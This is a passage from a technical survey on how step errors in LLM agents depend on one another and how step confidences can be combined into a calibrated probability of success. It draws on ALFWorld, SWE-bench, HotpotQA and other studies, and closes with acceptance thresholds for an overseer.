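This experiment is weak evidence about dependence. Only one of the four correlations has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. If there were no correlation in any condition, four independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 19% of the time. The questions were also unrelated, so no answer relied on an earlier one. Errors in real reasoning spread mainly through such reliance, so the near-zero correlations are little evidence about chains whose steps build on each other.

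### Dependence in household tasks

Lin and colleagues found clearer dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts, observes the result and chooses its next action. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes, and 416 episodes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct entered the analysis. Both models played 134 different games, with at most 50 steps per episode. Qwen averaged 33.5 steps per episode and succeeded in 51.4% of episodes, while Llama averaged 38.3 steps and succeeded in 31.7%.

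ALFWorld includes an expert planner that works out the remaining steps to the goal from any position, so every step can be labeled exactly. The most lenient label counts a step as correct if it doesn't lengthen the remaining plan. A stricter label requires the step to make progress, and another requires an action that the environment allows. The models played most games several times, so Lin and colleagues could calculate coupling within each game, which kept differences in difficulty between games from inflating it.

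| Label for a correct step | Coupling, Qwen3.5-9B (95% interval) | Coupling, Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't lengthen the plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| Allowed action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| Makes progress | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

Even weak coupling between step errors matters over many steps. With the lenient label, Qwen's marginal success rates for the first 20 steps multiply to 0.490, but the true probability of 20 correct steps was 0.622. At 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the true probability was 0.274, about twice as high. The upper limit on the gap between the product and the true probability was 0.233 at 20 steps and 0.757 at 50 steps, where it is too high to be of much use.

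For Qwen, coupling under the lenient label rises from 0.035 to 0.079 when all games are pooled, so more than half of the pooled figure seems to reflect some games being harder than others. An overseer who can't tell how hard a task is should still use the pooled figure, because a run of correct steps is then evidence that the task is easy.

Both models were underconfident about their steps in ALFWorld, unlike Qwen2.5 on the chained questions. Compared with the lenient label, Qwen's step confidence was 0.225 too low over the first ten steps and 0.311 too low over the last ten. For Llama, the figures were 0.107 and 0.133. In this case, low scores and positive coupling both make the product too low. The models' forecasts of overall success drifted toward overconfidence instead, and over the last ten steps they were too high by 0.420 for Qwen and 0.832 for Llama. An overseer therefore can't use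 the error in one kind of score to correct the other.

Confidence was also a weak predictor of mistakes. At the first incorrect step of an episode, it averaged 0.856 for Qwen and 0.844 for Llama. About 96% of Llama's steps were correct under the lenient label, so its usual confidence must have been around 0.84 too.

In roughly 60% of the episodes with an error, the agent later got back to a position as close to the goal as it was before the error. But only 10.0% of Qwen's episodes with an error and 7.8% of Llama's ended in success, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent undoing the error. Both recovery rates are less than half the 22% for the physics solutions, so the chance that every step is sound is closer to the chance of success here than it was there.

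These results cover two small open-weight models and one simulated environment. The Llama run also lost three of its 16 batches because the planner took too long, which may have removed some unusual positions.

### Choosing what counts as a successful step

For Qwen, changing the label raised the coupling more than tenfold, so a measure of dependence means little without a definition of step success. A counting task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) illustrates this. Partway through, the experimenter added 10 to a running count in the model's own output, and the model carried the wrong total forward in all 20 runs. Every later update was correct, so scoring steps on their updates gives a single error, while scoring them on the running total gives an error at every subsequent step. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to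 it in all 20 runs, usually after one step. An outside record of the facts can evidently break this kind of dependence.

Counting a step as successful if the task can still succeed after it avoids much of the difficulty in theory. Once success is impossible it stays impossible, so the task succeeds exactly when every step does, even if the agent retries or repairs its work. This label also rules out the earlier example in which one coin toss makes exactly one of two steps succeed, because a first step that guarantees the second will fail now counts as a failure itself.

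Confidences under this label already include doubts about earlier steps, so the last one is the chain confidence and needs no multiplying. But they are difficult to measure. Trainers of process verifiers sample many continuations from the same point, which is harder with agents because rerunning an action such as sending an email would send it again. "Possible" also needs a definition. ALFWorld's planner could check whether an expert would still have enough steps to finish, and an agent that had wandered for 30 steps might pass. But after an early error, the agents themselves succeeded only 2.9% of the time for Qwen and 5.6% for Llama, so a label based on what an expert could do would greatly overestimate their chances of success.

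Human labelling is an expensive alternative. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had two people independently look for the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs, with a third to settle disagreements. A step counted as an error if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Agreement on where the first mistake occurred was good but not perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

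### Errors after errors

Rahman and colleagues studied runs from agents built on several model families, including Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps were wrong when the previous step was right, compared with 40.4% when it was wrong. In computer-use tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Suppose the software rates applied to every run and depended only on the previous step. A run of 28 steps, the average length in the software tasks, would then be error-free with probability 0.97^28 = 0.43. Multiplying the marginal success rates would give only 0.26, because those rates also count the many errors that follow other errors. An overseer who wants the probability of an error-free run should therefore measure step accuracy when all earlier steps were correct. But the software rates pool easy and hard tasks, and hard tasks have more errors throughout, so part of the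 difference between 3.0% and 40.4% may not come from one error causing another.

The agents recovered from their first mistake and solved the task in 30.5% of runs, a much higher rate than in ALFWorld. Rahman and colleagues found that agents on software tasks often recovered without noticing the mistake, because feedback from the environment caught it. Agents on computer-use tasks noticed their mistakes more often but stayed stuck.

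*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an older example in which a GPT-4 agent's software edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Here too, a difficult file could cause both the first failure and the later ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors cause further errors by changing the history while keeping the task the same. Models were given a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the total properly, even if the previous total was wrong.

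Without written reasoning, most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The models lost some accuracy even with an error-free history, because the conversation was long. The largest models tested, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, largely avoided this loss but still did worse after errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not do worse after errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

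That result doesn't mean reasoning models are immune in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and asked them to check it before solving the problem. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of competition math problems.

| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |
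| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |

Both studies tested Qwen3 models and got opposite results. A likely reason is that Sinha and colleagues gave their models only wrong totals, so the models could calculate each update afresh, while Cheng and colleagues gave theirs a whole line of wrong reasoning about the same problem. The second setup is closer to a long reasoning chain. Telling the models that the reasoning was wrong didn't remove its effect. The effect was small for the stronger commercial models, so dependence measured on open-weight models may overstate theirs.

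Errors in the context can distort both the steps and their confidence scores. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered hard science questions, and more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. The models' confidence also rose when the conversation contained an earlier answer, even a wrong one. An inherited error could therefore raise a step's score.

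One remedy is to remove errors from the history, and Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only its most recent turns helped. But their task has no environment outside the conversation for an error to change. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that such experiments can't separate the record of an error from its consequences. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong file, removing that step from its history doesn't restore the file.

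### Failure rates over longer tasks

The product rule is simplest when every step has the same conditional confidence. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of this for whole tasks, with the time a person would need taking the place of the number of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate halves with every additional half-life T:

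Pr(success on a task of t minutes) = 2^(−t/T).

Ord based this on tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The models tested went up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. If its failure rate were constant, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

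Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew the proposal. A new analysis of METR's data, which included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5, had used a more flexible formula for the chance of success on a task of length t, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant during a task if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. The value of k matters a lot to an overseer who needs high reliability, because an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would reach 99% on tasks of 52 seconds if k = 1, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if k = 0.6.

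Even so, a falling curve doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. If half of all tasks have a failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half 10%, the rate across all tasks starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and the overall rate is about 1.5%, although the rate never changed within any task. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

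Repeated runs of the same task can show whether failure rates change during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a 30-minute task will both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task succeeds. If failure rates fall during a task, both runs will succeed less often than the single longer run, and if failure rates rise, more often. This assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

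Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. In the earlier set, the five most capable models, including o3 and GPT-5, all showed evidence of a rising rate when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the later set, three of the five models for which this comparison was possible did. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten most capable models in the later set showed a clear rise.

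A rising rate could mean that errors build up during a task, or that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations, because each task appears at only one length. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on shortened versions of the same task, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

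## Head-to-head tests on agents

Overconfidence and dependence between steps usually push the product of step scores in opposite directions, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a combined score is better than a single judgment of the whole run. Several studies have scored the same agent runs both ways. Their results differ, partly because some combine conditions for success, others token probabilities, and others the agent's stated confidence in each action. The results also depend heavily on whether the study first corrects the single judgment for overconfidence.

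### Overconfidence in a single judgment

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that the work was correct. This reviewer could read the code and the proposed changes but couldn't run anything. In another version, the researchers prompted the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating.

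| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate, ordinary review | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, looking for bugs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On average, each model's estimate was more than twice its success rate, and the estimates barely distinguished good work from bad. Agents that saw only the task and the existing code, before any attempt, ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviewers did (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64). With only 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that reading a plausible solution raises a model's confidence more than it improves its judgment.

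Looking for bugs lowered the calibration error by 0.12 or 0.13 for every model. The reviewer could be spotting more of the failures, or it could be lowering all its estimates by a similar amount. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing the drop on failed and successful attempts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by 0.12 on failures and 0.11 on successes, so looking for bugs added almost no information about which attempts had failed. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of every estimate by one fitted number and adds another, reduced the calibration error of the ordinary reviews to 0.01. Estimates fell by 0.18 on failures and 0.05 on successes for Gemini, and by 0.16 and 0.08 for Claude. These larger drops on failures would help distinguish them from successes, but neither difference is statistically significant.

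Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates made before and after each attempt. Taking the lower of the two cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, with almost no change in AUROC. Taking the higher gave a much better AUROC (0.68 and 0.65) but raised the calibration error to 0.44 and 0.46. Both estimates concern the same event, so probability theory gives no reason to take the lower one. Doing so improves calibration here because both estimates are too high.

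Estimates made during the run were no more useful, even though the models had more evidence by then. Claude's average estimate was 0.58 a quarter of the way through and 0.17 at three quarters, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

### Multiplying the conditions for success

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* compares a product of confidences with a single judgment by the same model. The method starts with the claim that the agent accomplished its task. A language model can then split a claim into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient, or restate a general claim in terms of the particular task. If an agent was asked to fix a function that skips the last item in a list, the parts might be that the bug is gone and that nothing else broke. The model could then restate the first part as "the modified loop processes every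 intended index exactly once."

The model attaches evidence from the agent's trajectory to each of the lowest-level claims, or leaves. It labels each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it, or showing that part of it remains unverified. If the agent ran the repaired function and got the right output, that supports the claim about the loop. If the agent gave up on running the project's tests, part of the claim remains unverified. A separate model call then uses the evidence and a shortened trajectory to give each leaf a confidence. The method multiplies these confidences together.

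In one run, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The leaves for the main objective, such as creating the case and notifying the employee, scored between 0.93 and 0.96, and their product was 0.71. Including further claims about record integrity and compliance with company policy lowered the product to 0.58.

The leaves are conditions that the final result must meet, not successive steps. The prompt tells the model to ignore how the agent reached that result, so a mistake that the agent later fixed shouldn't count. If the evidence is complete, this avoids one of the main weaknesses of multiplying step scores. In another run, an agent entered an invalid status, corrected it and completed the task. The graph recorded the mistake but not the correction, so one leaf scored 0.10 and the whole run 0.08.

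The tests used runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on three benchmarks. The agents succeeded in 73% of runs on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. They succeeded in 39% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, which consists of office work across systems such as email and personnel records, and in 49% on SkillsBench, which consists of long tasks with written instructions. Two other models, Qwen-3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the runs.

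| Benchmark and judge | ECE, one judgment | ECE, graph | AUROC, one judgment | AUROC, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, Qwen | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, GPT | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, Qwen | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, GPT | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| SkillsBench, Qwen | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SkillsBench, GPT | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

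The graph was better calibrated in every row. With Qwen as the judge, its improvement over single stated judgments held up on all three benchmarks under resampling of the tasks. On software runs from two other agent systems, the method lowered calibration error from 0.19 to 0.05 for Codex and from 0.19 to 0.11 for Claude Code, but AUROC also fell, from 0.63 to 0.61 and from 0.64 to 0.54 respectively. Each estimate with Qwen cost 4 to 7 cents, while the runs themselves cost 15 cents to about a dollar on average.

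The gain looks more modest in Brier scores. The graphs with Qwen scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three benchmarks. Assigning each run its agent's success rate would score about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25, so an overseer who already knew those rates could do about as well without reading any of the runs. But the graph doesn't need labelled results, and a single judgment by Qwen scored worse, at 0.22, 0.47 and 0.41.

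An ablation compared three versions of the method on separate development tasks, removing parts to see what each contributes. In the first, Qwen reasoned about sub-claims without building a graph and gave one confidence. In the second, it saw a finished graph and gave one overall confidence. The third was the full method.

| Version | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment, reasoning about sub-claims | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
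| One judgment, with the graph shown | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Leaf confidences multiplied | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Showing the graph hardly improved calibration, so the gain must come from scoring the leaves and multiplying. The ranking results are harder to interpret. In the second version, the prompt told the model to judge from the graph alone, without the trajectory, which may explain why its AUROC was the lowest. The first version saw the whole trajectory and ranked the runs best. (The paper gives 495 runs for this comparison, although the development set it describes has only 384.)

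### How much of the gain comes from lowering the score

If a judge gives 0.95 to almost everything, multiplying several of its scores brings the overall confidence closer to the success rate, even if the scores don't help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. About 18 leaves at 0.95, or nine at 0.90, would bring the product down to the 39% success rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym. The overall confidence therefore depends partly on how many leaves the model writes.

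The researchers also applied different combining rules to the same graphs and leaf scores. In the next table, each rule gives a number no higher than the one above it. SWE-Smith is a set of artificial software bugs.

| Rule | ECE, EnterpriseOps-Gym | AUROC | ECE, SWE-Smith | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
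| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

Calibration improves as the rules give lower scores, though the Fréchet bound's scores are probably too low. Ranking doesn't follow this pattern. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the minimum and both means ranked runs better than the product did, even though they were far worse calibrated. We would expect this if the product helps mainly by lowering scores that are too high. Hou and colleagues' belief-tree method, which learns from labelled data how unreliable the scores are, had a calibration error of 0.25 on the office tasks and 0.07 on the software bugs.

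The results with GPT-5.6 Sol also fit this explanation. Its graphs followed the intended structure better than Qwen's. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that sub-claims fully covered the claim above them 98% of the time in its own graphs and 79% of the time in Qwen's. Two other models also rated its graphs higher. But its combined scores were worse calibrated than Qwen's because they were too low. On EnterpriseOps-Gym they averaged 0.15, which is 0.24 below the success rate, and this gap accounts for its entire calibration error. Qwen's scores averaged 0.39, almost exactly the success rate. If the product works for the reason given in the theory, better graphs should lead to better probabilities, so Qwen's accurate average was probably partly luck.

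As a more direct test, the researchers recalibrated the scores with temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by a single number T fitted on the development tasks.

| Benchmark, with Qwen as judge | One judgment, before | One judgment, after | Graph, before | Graph, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
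| SkillsBench | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

After scaling, the graph stays ahead, but its lead in calibration error shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and from 0.30 to 0.08 on SkillsBench. Its lead in Brier score shrinks from 0.23 to 0.03 and from 0.17 to 0.02, respectively. Fitting one number therefore closes most of the original gap on these two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, scaling made both methods worse, probably because it was fitted on tasks with a different success rate.

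Even this comparison may make the graph look better than it is. Dividing the log-odds by T can move a score towards 0.5 but never past it. With T = 5, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.64, and no value of T can bring it down to the 39% success rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym. If a single judgment always starts above 0.5, it would still be at least 0.11 too high on average after scaling. Platt scaling can move scores past 0.5, and it worked very well on GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews, but *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* doesn't include it in the recalibration test.

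With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and from 0.54 to 0.65 on SkillsBench. Lowering the scores without changing their order can't produce such gains. Scoring each condition separately seems to have helped this judge detect differences between runs that it missed when asked for one number. With Qwen as the judge, ranking was about the same on those two benchmarks and worse on SWE-Bench Verified, so the benefit depends on the judge.

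### Combining token probabilities across turns

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran five models as agents on four sets of tool-use tasks. In three sets, the agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The fourth, BFCL-v4, tests requests that take several turns. They scored the agent's action in each turn by its token probabilities, then combined the turns by taking the average, lowest, first or last score. Their main comparison didn't test the product rule, which would multiply the scores across turns.

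The choice of rule could determine whether higher confidence went with success or failure. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, averaging one score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, but using only the first turn gave 0.228, meaning that failed runs usually had higher confidence than successful ones. The task set also mattered. For GPT-4o mini, taking the lowest value of another score across turns gave 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telecoms tasks. Of the 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Many of these could be noise, but for 21 the whole 95% interval was below 0.5.

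The model that had acted as the agent also made the single judgment. It read the trajectory up to its last action and assessed whether it had succeeded. In one version, the confidence was the probability the model assigned to the word "True", and in another it was a number the model generated. On BFCL-v4, the first version had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models.

Bouchard and Chauhan also picked the best method of each type for every pairing of model and task set. Their results averaged 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.63 for token probabilities. Picking with hindsight gives an advantage to token probabilities, which had many more combinations of score and rule to choose from. An overseer who had to choose one rule in advance would do worse.

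Self-assessment wasn't reliable everywhere. On the airline tasks, the probability of "True" had an AUROC as low as 0.23, for a model that succeeded on about a fifth of the 50 tasks. The calibration error of self-assessment ranged from 0.05, for GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on the telecoms tasks, to 0.56. Running the agent three more times and checking whether it used the same tools gave an average AUROC of 0.71, slightly better than self-assessment, but took much more computation.

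These results are evidence against combining token probabilities with an untested rule. They are weaker evidence against combining step scores in general, because token probabilities partly reflect how a step is worded.

### A running product and a step count

Lin and colleagues directly tested the product of step confidences. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent had at most six steps, and at each step it could search for articles or give an answer. It also stated its confidence in the current action and the chance that its final answer would be right. The product of the action confidences so far can be compared with this stated chance of success.

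They also included a baseline that ignores everything the agent says and predicts success from the number of steps taken so far, using a relationship learned from other runs. They ran the same comparison in ALFWorld, the simulated household where agents have up to 50 steps. The table pools the estimates made at every step.

| Task and model | Estimate | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
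| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Running product | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Step count | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Running product | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Stated chance of success | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Step count | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Running product | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Stated chance of success | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
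| | Step count | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

The running product beat the stated chance of success on every measure, but its success in ALFWorld gives little reason to think that the confidences themselves were informative. A running product can only fall as a run gets longer. In ALFWorld, failing runs tend to continue until the step limit while successful ones finish early, so any number that shrinks at each step will rank runs fairly well. The product did no better than the step count for Qwen3.5-9B and significantly worse for Llama.

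HotpotQA is better evidence for the product. Most runs took exactly three steps, so the step count gave little information, and the product ranked runs significantly better. But pooling all the steps hides how the calibration of both the product and the stated chance of success changed during a run. The product started well above the success rate, because early on it covers only the first action or two and doesn't account for later errors, and then fell below it. The stated chance of success moved in the opposite direction, from 0.17 too low at the first step to 0.32 too high at the sixth, though only 15 runs lasted that long.

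Lin and colleagues then gave the same 300 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. It answered 71.7% correctly, compared with 65.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, but it was overconfident at every step. Its stated chance of success had a calibration error of 0.248, about twice Qwen's, and the product of its step confidences was not clearly better. The stated chance and the product both had calibration errors more than 0.2 above that of the step count, and Brier scores about 0.05 worse. But both ranked runs better than the step count, which had an AUROC of 0.495.

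The step count had an advantage because it was fitted to labelled runs. When Lin and colleagues used the HotpotQA results to recalibrate Qwen's stated chance of success, its calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, lower than the product's, but its AUROC stayed at 0.59. In ALFWorld, recalibrating Llama's stated chance of success gave nearly every run the same low number. This brought the calibration error below 0.001, but the Brier score was 0.098, the same as for a constant forecast.

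### Learned combiners

If no fixed rule works everywhere, an overseer with enough past results could learn one. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, propose Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which calculates 48 features from the token probabilities in a trajectory. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how steady it is within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps and the length of the run. A logistic regression turns the features into a probability of success:

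confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_1 x_1 + … + w_48 x_48 + b))),

where the x's are the features and the weights w and constant b come from labelled runs. A reduced version sets many weights to zero, which helps when there are only a few hundred runs to learn from.

The reduced version outperformed the agent's stated confidence on all three main benchmarks. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, calibration error fell from 0.454 to 0.102 and AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.121 to 0.068 and AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.752. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644.

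Part of the improvement in calibration comes from having labels. On GPQA, temperature scaling of the last step's average token probability already reached an error of 0.139. But its AUROC was only 0.610, so the other features added information about which runs would fail. The main results don't include a recalibrated version of the stated confidence, which would be the fairest single-judgment baseline.

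The learned weights transferred unevenly to new tasks. On HotpotQA, a reduced combiner trained on SimpleQA worked slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, one trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects, had a calibration error of 0.504, compared with 0.031 for one trained on that exam. The two ranked the runs almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.644, but the MMLU-Pro combiner's probabilities were far off because the new questions were much harder.

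Training on more varied tasks improved calibration. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, a combiner trained on seven other datasets had a calibration error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself. The combiner trained on GAIA was better at ranking, however (0.686 against 0.647).

Lin and colleagues describe two other methods that try to model how uncertainty spreads through a run. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) adds up the uncertainty of each step, using learned weights that give more influence to steps that are critical in their situation. UProp estimates how much each decision depends on information the model lacks. It samples alternative courses of action and adds up the uncertainty from each decision, given what came before. Both methods address the objection that simply multiplying step confidences treats every step alike, but their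 measures of risk or uncertainty would still need to be converted into a probability of success.

These comparisons did not test either method directly. Lin and colleagues left both out because their single runs lacked the extra samples or trained weights the methods need. Bouchard and Chauhan tested simplified versions of SAUP, adapted to the data they had. The best version averaged an AUROC of 0.43 on the customer-service tasks, which is below chance and below the 0.53 from using only the last turn. The original method might do better with the training data it was designed for.

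The table below compares combined scores with single judgments. In the last two columns, the combined score's figure comes first. Qwen-3.8 27B was the judge for the products of success conditions.

| Task | Combining rule | Compared with | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Product of success conditions | One stated confidence | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.57 / 0.66 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Product of success conditions | One stated confidence | 0.13 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
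| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Product, after temperature scaling | One stated confidence, after temperature scaling | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| SkillsBench | Product of success conditions | One stated confidence | 0.11 / 0.41 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex | Lower of the estimates before and after the attempt | Estimate after the attempt | 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 0.58 |
| Tool use, five models on four task sets | Best token-probability rule in each case | Better of two self-assessments in each case | No average given | 0.63 / 0.69 |
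| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Running product | Stated chance of success | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.59 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Running product | Stated chance of success | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.73 / 0.53 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Running product | Stated chance of success | 0.09 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| GPQA | Learned from 48 features | One stated confidence | 0.10 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.59 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Learned from 48 features | One stated confidence | 0.03 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.61 |

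## What an overseer can do with the combined number

An overseer usually has to accept a result, discard it or send it to a person for checking. How confident the overseer must be to accept it depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a check takes. These two factors also determine whether the choice of combining rule affects the decision.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

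Let R be the probability that a result is right, L the loss from accepting a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that catches every error. Accepting without a check has an expected loss of (1 − R)L, so acceptance is cheaper than checking when

R > 1 − c/L.

If a right result is worth V, discarding a result unchecked is better than checking it when R is below c/V. Suppose a wrong arrival time costs the traveller $50, a right one is worth $40, and a check costs $15. The overseer should discard results below 0.38, check those between 0.38 and 0.70, and accept those above 0.70.

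The next table applies the acceptance threshold to four figures for the train example. The 0.59 comes from adding up the doubts, the 0.64 from the product and the 0.80 from the minimum. The 0.76 comes from the argument graph and includes a second, independent derivation of the holiday timetable.

| Cost of a check | Threshold | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.90 | Check | Check | Check | Check |
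| $11 | 0.78 | Check | Check | Check | Accept |
| $15 | 0.70 | Check | Check | Accept | Accept |
| $20 | 0.60 | Check | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| $25 | 0.50 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The four figures lead to different decisions only if the loss from a check is between 20% and 41% of the loss from a wrong acceptance. When the loss from a wrong acceptance is 100 times the loss from a check, the threshold for acceptance is 0.99, and all four figures are well below it. The choice of rule can still matter at that threshold for longer chains of very reliable steps. For 100 steps at 0.999 each, the minimum is 0.999 and the product is 0.90, so an overseer would accept the result using the minimum but check it using the product.

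Using the wrong figure costs little if the true probability R is near the threshold t. Accepting a result that needed a check costs L(t − R) on average. When R is 0.64, an overseer who relies on the minimum step confidence loses about $3 per result at a threshold of 0.70 and about $7 at 0.78.

The traveller loses $50 only if the arrival time is wrong, so R should be the probability that the final answer is right, even if some of the reasoning is flawed. Applying the recovery rate from the physics solutions raises this probability from 0.64 to 0.72, which is above the acceptance threshold of 0.70.

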